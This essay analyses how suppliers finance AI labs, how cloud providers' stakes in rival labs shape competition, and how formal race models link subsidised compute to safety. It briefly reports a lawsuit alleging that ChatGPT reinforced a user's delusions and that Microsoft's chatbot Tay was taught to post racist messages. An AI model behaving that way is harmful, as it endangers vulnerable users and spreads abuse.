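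When Anthropic listed, Nvidia bought $10 billion of its shares, or 0.91 percent of the company, as part of a $26 billion sale to seven suppliers at the public price. Nvidia's rival AMD bought $2.5 billion, and this was more openly tied to chip sales. Cape Fear Advisors found that the purchase fulfilled part of a promise AMD made in an agreement to supply Anthropic with hardware.

Nvidia also supports the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. In September 2025, it agreed to pay through April 2032 for any capacity that one of them, CoreWeave, couldn't sell to other customers. The deal was initially worth $6.3 billion. By late October 2025, Nvidia had promised to spend $26 billion renting cloud capacity and had guaranteed up to $860 million of a partner's lease payments.

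A guarantee can be a subsidy even if Nvidia never pays anything. Suppose a data center company can borrow $1 billion at 11 percent on its own, or at 7 percent if Nvidia promises to repay the loan if the company can't. The guarantee saves the company $40 million a year in interest. If Nvidia provides it for free, the whole saving is a subsidy, since an unrelated guarantor would charge a fee.

If demand for AI dropped, many of the companies Nvidia supports would struggle at once, and Nvidia would have to keep its promises to pay their bills while its own chip sales were shrinking.

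Lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Firmus, a data center operator backed by Nvidia, withdrew a planned $5 billion share offering in October and said it would look for private money instead. CoreWeave's newest loan cost one percentage point more, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a review of that week's financing. If such companies can't borrow elsewhere, Nvidia will have to choose between financing more of its sales and selling fewer chips.

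### Lucent's loans

The usual cautionary example of vendor finance is Lucent, the telephone equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996. In the late 1990s, new phone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment. By September 2000, it had promised about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

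Winstar, which used radio links to connect office buildings, was one of the largest borrowers. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US appeals court later upheld a ruling that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make the company buy equipment it didn't yet need, so that Lucent could meet its quarterly revenue targets. Lucent had to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid before it failed, plus interest.

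Other borrowers failed too, and Lucent set aside roughly $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in 2001. Its revenue fell from about $34 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The lost sales hurt Lucent far more than the bad loans did. The industry had built too much capacity, and Lucent's lending had contributed to the excess.

Amazon has paid or promised about $83 billion to Anthropic and OpenAI, although some of this depends on conditions. By Lucent's standard, that is small compared with Amazon's total yearly revenue (about 10 percent) but very large compared with the yearly revenue of the cloud business that receives the labs' money (45 percent). Amazon could survive losing the whole amount, but its cloud business would find it much harder to replace the labs' orders.

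Lucent's customers had to repay their loans on schedule. The AI labs have little to repay if growth slows, because Amazon and Google mostly hold shares or notes that can turn into shares. But the labs have also promised suppliers minimum payments for compute, and could default on those. Another difference is that the leading AI labs have a lot of revenue, while Winstar never had enough paying customers to support its network.

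### Do suppliers pay customers to buy?

The economist Dean Baker argued in November 2026 that AI suppliers are paying their customers to buy from them. If so, the suppliers' sales figures overstate how much people want AI. The main reply is that outside customers now provide most of the labs' revenue.

Anthropic took in about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent about $19 billion on compute and infrastructure, so customers covered the whole compute bill. The company still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

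Some of that revenue comes from the suppliers themselves, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Claude in their own products. Anthropic told investors that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic depends on a few friendly buyers but doesn't rule it out, because 11,900 customers spending the minimum would account for only about $1.2 billion.

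Suppliers also provided only part of Anthropic's capital. The company had raised $141 billion by the middle of 2026. In November, it sold $26 billion of shares to suppliers and, based on the figures in Anthropic (2026), about $93.5 billion to the public. Amazon, Google and the other six suppliers in the November sale contributed at least $67 billion of the combined total, or about a quarter.

Baker's criticism fits OpenAI better. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its $38 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon's investment could cover 36 percent of the $138 billion total. OpenAI also has many outside customers, but their payments don't cover its costs, so part of the money it spends on compute comes from investors, including the firms that sell it the compute.

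A lab could get all its revenue from outside customers and still rely on its suppliers to pay half its compute bill, so the share of revenue from outside customers doesn't show whether it depends on them. A better test is whether the lab could keep buying as much compute if its suppliers stopped investing. Anthropic could have done so for a while in late 2026. OpenAI could also have drawn on its savings for some time, but it would eventually have had to find other investors or buy less compute.

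### More compute, sooner?

Vendor finance probably helped Anthropic buy compute sooner in its early years. In early 2025, the company couldn't have paid its compute bill without outside money. Other investors were interested, but they might have offered less or taken longer. Amazon's $8 billion therefore sped up Anthropic's compute purchases, though by less than if nobody else had been willing to invest.

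By 2026, Anthropic was short of chips rather than money. Outside investors were offering far more per share than Amazon paid, and Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute despite its huge cash reserves. Another $5 billion from Amazon would have bought extra compute that year only if it also moved Anthropic ahead of other customers waiting for capacity. Anthropic may have sold shares to Amazon at such a low price as a way of paying for faster access.

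Moving one lab ahead in the queue for chips makes a rival lab or an ordinary business wait longer, without adding to the industry's supply. Suppliers do build more data centers when a well-funded lab promises to use them, but this takes years to increase total capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic has signed $213.8 billion of contracts that can end early or that depend on another company's financing, buildings or permits. It expects to spend only $4.3 billion under these contracts by September 2027.

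These investments matter most to labs whose revenue doesn't yet cover their compute costs, such as Anthropic in early 2025 and OpenAI in late 2026. Amazon's $50 billion pledge to OpenAI is larger than the $45 billion of cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2026. Without money from suppliers, OpenAI would have had to raise more from other investors, probably on worse terms, or train its next models with less compute.

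## Owning part of a competing lab

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models and also own shares in labs with competing models. In most industries, the worry is that such a stake will make the two firms compete less. With AI, critics worry more often that the money strengthens the rival and pushes all labs to move faster. Both effects are possible because the owner shares in the rival's profit, may gain influence over its decisions, and, if it is a cloud provider, profits from selling it compute.

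### Why buy into a rival?

Siegler describes the stakes as hedges on the firms' own AI work. If a firm's models fall behind those of a lab it partly owns, the firm still gains from that lab's success.

The firms' internal documents include other reasons for the partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the three main partnerships, quotes one cloud provider that saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In another document, executives agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. One provider put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for the deal. One wanted to keep a leading lab from training only on a competitor's chips. FTC staff removed the names, so some of these providers may be the same company.

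A firm that treats a partnership as temporary plans to use what it learns to join the race later, while a firm that doesn't want to pay for both its own frontier models and its partner's leaves much of the racing to the partner.

### A share of the rival's profit

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes financial interest, a right to part of a firm's profit, from corporate control, power over its decisions. Investors often have both, but the two change behavior in different ways.

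Suppose a cloud provider owns 15 percent of a lab and is considering an upgrade to its own model that would shift 100 units of profit from the lab to itself. Its stake in the lab would lose 15 units of value, so it would gain only 85 overall. If the upgrade costs 90, the provider wouldn't go ahead, though a rival with no stake in the lab would.

The same thing happens in a race for a single prize. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Spending that raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points at the lab's expense is worth 10 to a firm with no stake in the lab. The part-owner receives 15 even if the lab wins, so the same spending is worth 8.5 to it.

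A company that owns part of a competing lab has less reason to compete with that lab, but not with others. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, for example, give it no reason to compete less with Google. The lab has no reason to compete less with its part-owner either, since it owns none of the part-owner's shares, and the money it received may help it compete harder.

There is little evidence on the size of this effect. Several studies found that competition weakens when the same investment funds own small stakes across an industry. O'Brien and Waehrer reviewed this research in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) and concluded that its findings were not well established. The reasoning is more direct when one competitor owns part of another, but it doesn't show how much a 15 percent stake slows a cloud provider's own lab.

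### Influence over the rival's decisions

Control can do more damage to competition than a share of profit. If the cloud provider also controlled the lab it owns 15 percent of, it would keep all of each extra $1 its own models earned but bear only 15 cents of each $1 the lab lost. It would therefore gain from earning an extra $1 even if that made the lab lose $6.66, whereas a firm that owned the whole lab would gain only if the lab lost less than $1. For this reason, in Salop and O'Brien's framework, control combined with a small financial interest can harm competition more than a full merger.

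Such an owner might hold back the lab's next model until its own was ready. The delay could leave more time for safety testing, but the owner would have no particular reason to use the time for that.

Amazon and Google can't vote their shares in Anthropic, so they lack the simplest form of control. But a cloud provider can still influence a lab through its contracts or by deciding how soon the lab gets scarce chips.

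### Profit from supplying the rival

A part-owner that sells compute to the lab has a reason to want the lab to spend more. When the lab spends another $1 on the owner's compute, the owner earns its profit margin, *m*, but the lab's profit falls by $1, which costs the owner its share of the lab, *s*. If the spending only offsets a competitor's spending and wins the lab no customers, the owner gains *m* − *s*. With a 40 percent margin and a 15 percent stake, that is 25 cents.

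This can reverse the owner's decision about the upgrade. Suppose again that the upgrade takes 100 of profit from the lab, and that the lab then spends *X* on the owner's compute to avoid losing more. Compared with an unconnected rival, the owner's gain from the upgrade differs by

*mX* − *s*(100 + *X*).

If this is positive, the owner has more reason to launch the upgrade than a firm with no ties to the lab. With a 40 percent margin and a 15 percent stake, that happens once *X* exceeds 60. The table shows the result when *X* is 80.

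| Stake in the lab | 10% margin on compute | 40% margin on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | +23 |
| 15% | −19 | +5 |
| 27% | −41 | −17 |

A small stake with a high margin therefore favors a faster race the most. But if the owner could sell the same chips to other customers at the same price, as Amazon probably could in 2026, *m* is effectively zero and only the stake matters.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

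OpenAI first came to Microsoft as a customer asking for cheap compute. Emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show Microsoft executives debating in 2017 and 2018 whether to keep offering the lab discounts. Several saw little benefit to Microsoft in OpenAI's research, which then included training software to play video games. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would go to Amazon and complain about Microsoft's cloud.

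By June 2019, Scott had become more worried about Google. He wrote in an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress (Confino, 2024) and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in machine learning (Windows Central). Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business.

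Scott was also struck by how the leading labs' ambitions were changing the design of data centers and chips. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), the court's copy of the exchange, shows that Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the finance chief, saying it explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. Microsoft thus expected a demanding customer to improve its cloud and give it access to better models. This is a race motive, though the emails are about catching up with Google rather than releasing any product by a certain date.

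Microsoft invested $1 billion the following month and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI had to move its software to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. In 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI and said it was one of the five most powerful publicly known.

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to figures collected by the FTC. Press reports said that much of the roughly $10 billion it promised in January 2023 came as cloud credits. Compute was a safer way to invest than cash. One cloud provider in the FTC study reasoned that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

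In return, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's future profit, reportedly capped at $92 billion, along with part of its revenue and a license to its models. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft could continue the work without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." A part-owner with such broad rights to a lab's technology depends much less on the lab's survival than an ordinary shareholder does.

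The license originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could decide when the lab had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep a commercial partner from obtaining such a system, but it also gave the two companies opposing interests in when the board made that decision.

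Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft exchanged its profit rights for a stake of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, in the new company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right to match other providers' offers of compute. The new terms also required an independent panel to confirm any announcement of AGI.

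The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with others. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, said the earlier contract had prevented this, and in November 2025 he announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence". The old restriction probably held Microsoft back in the race more than a financial stake alone would have, since a stake only makes competing less profitable.

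Customers who wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software through a cloud provider still had to use Azure. In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that appeared to conflict with this requirement, and Microsoft considered legal action, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter in April with an amended agreement, which Microsoft (2026) announced as a simplification of their partnership.

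| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling models through other clouds | Barred for programmers' access to the models, with an exception for US national security customers | Allowed for all products, though new ones normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
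| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling its products | None |

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for an end to its payments to OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

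A share of revenue gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to grow even at a loss. Suppose OpenAI sells $100 of subscriptions that cost $120 to serve. After paying Microsoft $20, it loses $40. With a 23 percent stake, Microsoft would bear about $9 of that loss and still come out about $11 ahead, before counting any profit on the compute. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, OpenAI would lose only $20 on the same sales, but Microsoft would bear about $4.60 of that and receive no share of the revenue.

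The April agreement also weakens Microsoft's interest in a race. As OpenAI runs more of its work on other clouds, Microsoft will earn less from each extra dollar OpenAI spends on compute, but its stake in OpenAI will still lose just as much value. OpenAI can now reach customers who use Amazon or Google, so it has more to gain from having the best model.

### Stakes in both labs

Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 reports that by August 2026 Amazon held about 5 percent of OpenAI and had paid the full $50 billion it had pledged, including a final $35 billion for which OpenAI had met neither condition. Amazon also held 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the November listing. Siegler estimated in March that Microsoft held about 23 percent of OpenAI and 1.3 percent of Anthropic, having paid $5 billion for the Anthropic stake.

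If $100 of profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon's stakes in the labs gain about $10 and Microsoft's lose about $22. Amazon therefore favors Anthropic and Microsoft favors OpenAI, though Amazon's preference is weaker. Amazon also wants both labs to use its Trainium chips and offer their models to its cloud customers, so it has reasons to keep both from failing.

If the labs each spent another 100 on compute and neither gained any customers, Amazon's shares would lose 19.6 and Microsoft's 24.3. If all 200 went to one company's cloud at a 40 percent margin, that company would earn 80, far more than its loss. But the labs divide their spending among several providers. If Amazon and Microsoft each received only a quarter of it, each would earn 20, which would barely cover Amazon's loss and leave Microsoft down about 4.

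A part-owner of both labs may therefore prefer that they race less, unless it supplies most of their compute. But it may not be able to slow them down, since neither Amazon nor Microsoft controls either lab, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could raise antitrust problems.

Microsoft's tie to Anthropic is mostly through compute. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and because Microsoft owns only about 1 percent of Anthropic, a fall in Anthropic's profit costs it almost nothing. By the earlier formula, this kind of tie favors a faster race the most. It also protects Microsoft if its larger investment in OpenAI does badly.

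### What the FTC study found

The best public evidence on these contracts comes from the FTC study. In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and related internal documents. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered the reasons for each deal and the cloud providers' influence over the development and launch of the labs' products. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025 with many names and passages removed.

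The staff found that the cloud providers had more than a claim on profit, although their rights varied from one partnership to another:

- **Influence.** At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with the lab, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Earlier, one person had sat on both companies' boards for over three years.
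- **Release terms.** At least one lab couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for itself.
- **Technology.** Providers could see model specifications and development methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In some cases, the companies placed engineers inside each other's teams.
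- **Business information.** Providers received confidential financial and customer data. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure.

The release terms affect the race most directly. A lab that has to launch on two services at once must wait until both are ready, which may delay a release by days or weeks. Engineers would probably spend that time getting the model to run on the partner's systems. The terms also give the provider's customers each new model immediately, so the lab can't try it on a smaller group of its own paying users first.

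Access to a partner lab's technology probably speeds up the provider's own lab. One document warned that providers might end up "cloning" their partners' research. A lab that expects its partner to copy its methods has a shorter lead over competitors and more reason to use it quickly.

The staff raised three concerns. First, providers might favor their partners when renting out scarce chips, and the partnerships might concentrate skilled researchers in a few firms. In 2023, one provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Second, spending commitments and specialized chips could make it hard for labs to change providers. Third, providers might use confidential information from their partners, or from other labs on their platforms, to design competing products.

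All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, according to the FTC, but two of them objected to the section on these concerns. Ferguson argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support predictions about the industry, and he told readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He did not object to the account of the contracts, and he warned that large technology firms might control AI developers to blunt competition.

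Commissioner Holyoak shared his objection (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025). She also thought the agency might later examine whether contracts between these companies impose design requirements that restrict free speech. A similar clause could require a lab to complete safety tests before a release, but the published report doesn't describe one.

Ferguson's objection is fair but limited. The staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope, and they didn't compare these labs with similar labs that had other funders. The report is good evidence that providers held these rights in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how often they used them. OpenAI is also no longer bound by some of the restrictions.

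### Who pays for harm?

A part-owner shares in the profit from a release but usually isn't liable for any harm it causes. In a 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem, the economist Steven Shavell showed that firms too poor to pay for the harm they might cause tend to take too little care.

Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and $300 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 1 percent. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. A lab with $100 billion would do it if it had to pay for any harm. A lab with $20 billion can't lose more than it has, so testing reduces its expected loss by only $200 million, and it would release the model without the extra tests.

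Shavell found that the problem is less severe if a firm has to pay only when it was careless. If courts regard the extra testing as reasonable care, the poorer lab can avoid all liability by doing it. That saves the lab 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million, which is more than the testing costs. But courts would have to decide how much testing is reasonable for a frontier model, with few precedents to guide them.

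OpenAI and Anthropic each hold enough cash to pay for $50 billion of harm, so the funding that speeds up their training also gives them more to lose from carelessness. Shavell's problem is more serious for smaller labs, and for a catastrophe too large for even Microsoft to pay for.

Investors face a different calculation because the law normally limits a shareholder's loss to the value of its shares. Suppose a lab with $40 billion would save $400 million by testing now, at a cost of $300 million. The lab would prefer to test, and so would an investor that owns 15 percent of it, since the investor's share of the saving is $60 million and its share of the cost is $45 million. But if the investor also sells the lab compute and would lose $80 million in profit because testing delays the release, it is better off if the lab doesn't test. It might still favor testing if it thought an accident would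 reduce demand for AI, and so for compute, for years.

Liability can also discourage investors from getting involved in safety. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company isn't liable merely because it owns a polluting subsidiary, but can be if it ran the polluting facility itself. If courts treated AI similarly, an investor that took part in a lab's release decisions would face more legal risk than one that never asked about them.

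Cloud providers aren't always passive shareholders, though. Microsoft puts OpenAI's models in its own products. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued both companies, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The suit accused Microsoft of approving a 2024 model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. A ruling for the estate on that point would give funders a much stronger reason to check a lab's testing.

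A large firm that releases a model under its own name also risks its reputation in its other businesses. In December 2022, Google's leaders told employees that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because people trust its search results. Two months later, its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The drop also reflected fears that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so it may have given Google's managers reason both to check their models and to release them sooner.

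In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release because users had taught it to post racist messages. It still rushed out a new version of Bing in 2023, so having a well-known brand to protect doesn't guarantee that a company will be careful. But a company can avoid some of the risk to its reputation by funding an outside lab, because when ChatGPT makes a harmful mistake, the headlines are mostly about OpenAI.

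### Have investors pushed for caution?

Microsoft's response to Altman's dismissal is the clearest known case of an investor using its power over a frontier lab. OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to the company's mission rather than to investors, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors left. Messages disclosed in the Musk lawsuit show that Altman and Nadella had discussed candidates for the new board.

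Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. Its influence came from having enough money and compute to hire OpenAI's whole staff, and the rights to the technology they would need to continue their work. The episode weakened the board, which OpenAI had created to put its mission ahead of profit. But the directors didn't dismiss Altman to stop a particular release, and many employees had their own reasons for wanting him back, including a planned sale of their shares.

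Microsoft has also taken part in arrangements meant to encourage caution. It set up a joint board with OpenAI to approve releases of their most capable models, though it later acknowledged testing a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's own board in 2024, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors, partly to work together on safety and security. Outsiders can't tell whether those meetings have ever changed a release date.

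There is even less public evidence about Amazon and Google. There is no well-documented case of either company asking Anthropic to release a model earlier or later than it wanted. They could still pressure Anthropic privately in talks about chips or the next investment.

Some early investors bought shares in Anthropic because they cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety research, invested about $500 million the following year. FTX then collapsed, and in 2024 its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to the highest bidders, including an Abu Dhabi state fund and the trading firm Jane Street.

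## What subsidies do to safety in models of a race

A backer can change how careful a lab is without mentioning safety, because the backer's money changes what the lab can afford and how close its rivals are. Formal models of AI races show how this might work. They differ on whether cheaper compute makes labs more careful, mostly because of a few assumptions about the harm, the customers and the prize.

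### A race without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple race that many later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

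A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. Safety rises with *μ*, because lowering safety improves a team's chance of winning less when teams differ more in capability.

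The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team takes more risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows its lead is small. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, since a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win against many others.

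The model does not include funding, so a backer could affect safety only by changing the number of teams or their capabilities. The effect of raising a team's capability depends on which team gets the help. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, known to both, and enmity of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead, 0.4, without falling behind. That safety level leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a backer raised the weaker team to 0.8, the lead would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would grow to 90 percent. If the backer raised the leader to 1 instead, the risk would fall to 50 percent.

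### The price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, gave compute a price. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between safety, *X*, and performance, *Y*. These produce

*p* = *B* × *Y*^β and *s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ).

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. If θ is high, each gain in performance undoes much of the safety work. θ can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars if the market counts only safe cars as performing well.

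A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner earns a prize of 1 if no disaster happens. If one does, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*. Each developer also pays for its compute.

Suppose developers respond to a lower price by multiplying both kinds of compute by *c*. The odds of safety then change by a factor of

*c*^(α − θβ).

With square-root returns, α and β are both 0.5. If developers double both inputs when θ is 1.5, the factor is about 0.84, which lowers a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 90 percent to 88.3 percent. When θ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, and the same developer's chance rises from 90 percent to 91.5 percent. When θ is 1, the chance doesn't change.

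A lab could therefore double its compute for both safety and performance and still become more dangerous. At θ = 1.5, a lab that doubles its performance compute needs about 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep its risk constant. If it began with 10 units for safety and 90 for performance, it would need about 28 units for safety once performance reached 180, which would raise safety's share from 10 to nearly 14 percent.

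Developers can change the split when the price falls, but Jensen and colleagues found that this doesn't reverse the result. When developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. With square-root returns, α/β is 1. Each developer wants more performance to get ahead of the others, although their efforts cancel out, and ignores the damage its own disaster would do to the others.

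This is a numerical finding rather than a proof. The model is too complicated to solve on paper, so the researchers computed the equilibrium (the choices that no developer would want to change alone) for many combinations of parameters and checked that the pattern held each time.

### Subsidizing one developer

Cloud providers often charge different customers different prices, and Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. They found that a small discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely, unless θ is low, but a large enough discount can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as one likes.

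The reason is that extra performance does much less for a developer that is already almost certain to win. One percent more performance adds about 0.25 percentage points to an even chance of winning and still adds 0.24 points to a 60 percent chance, but it adds only 0.01 points to a 99 percent chance.

A small subsidy that raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent therefore leaves it wanting performance almost as much as before, and lets it buy more. If θ is high, the extra performance makes safety harder. The rival also wants performance almost as much as before, but it has less to lose from a disaster because it is less likely to win the prize. If the subsidy is large enough to give the developer a 99 percent chance of winning, more performance hardly helps either of them. The favored developer can then spend its subsidized compute on safety, and it has more to lose from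 a disaster. If a disaster would destroy the prize and also do the developer damage equal to the prize's value, the developer's expected loss from a disaster rises from 1.5 times that value, at a 50 percent chance of winning, to almost twice that value.

This result holds only if a disaster would hurt the developers more than losing the prize would. Otherwise a rival with no hope of winning would have little reason to be careful. The result also assumes that the prize is the same size however capable the winning system is. A real lab earns more from a better model even when it has no close competitor, so it might keep spending on performance. The large subsidy also works by making rivals practically unable to compete, so it would look much like the exclusion that competition law tries to prevent.

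For a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends partly on who can cause a disaster.

| Who gets the subsidy | If any developer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| The more productive developer | Safer than helping its rival if θ is high enough, less safe if θ is low | Safer than helping its rival if θ is above −1 |
| The developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | Safer if the two disagree strongly enough |
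| The developer that expects a disaster to cost it more | Less safe if θ is low, unclear if it is higher | Mostly the same, with exceptions near θ = 0 |

When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to invest in safety, and subsidizing the more productive one widens its lead and takes some pressure off it. When θ is low, both invest willingly, and a wider gap mainly forces the weaker one to cut back on safety. Even where subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing its rival, subsidizing neither can be safer still. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safest at the highest values of θ.

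The results on cautious developers complicate the reasoning of investors who backed Anthropic because they cared about safety. If a cautious developer gets cheap compute, a less cautious rival may respond by cutting more corners than the cautious one can make up for. Helping the less cautious developer can be safer, because it then has less reason to cut corners, and its careful rival won't give up much safety to keep pace. Helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is almost trivially easy. These results assume that even the cautious developer wants to win, so they don't apply to one that cares only about safety.

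An experiment with human players supports the idea that pressure on the weaker side matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback. Players' unsafe choices depended on their early moves, their opponent's moves, and fear of falling behind, even if they had no particular taste for risk. A lab's managers might respond to a subsidized rival in the same way, though the players risked only their own position in a game.

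### More labs and larger budgets

Funding can also stop a lab from dropping out of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a period when AI rapidly improves AI. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

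A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard, roughly the added-up monthly chances of catastrophe, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a one-month lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Both terms grow with the number of labs, the first because each lab bears only part of the hazard it creates, and the second because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers for three labs, the threshold is 8.3 percent, but labs that chose a common pace would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

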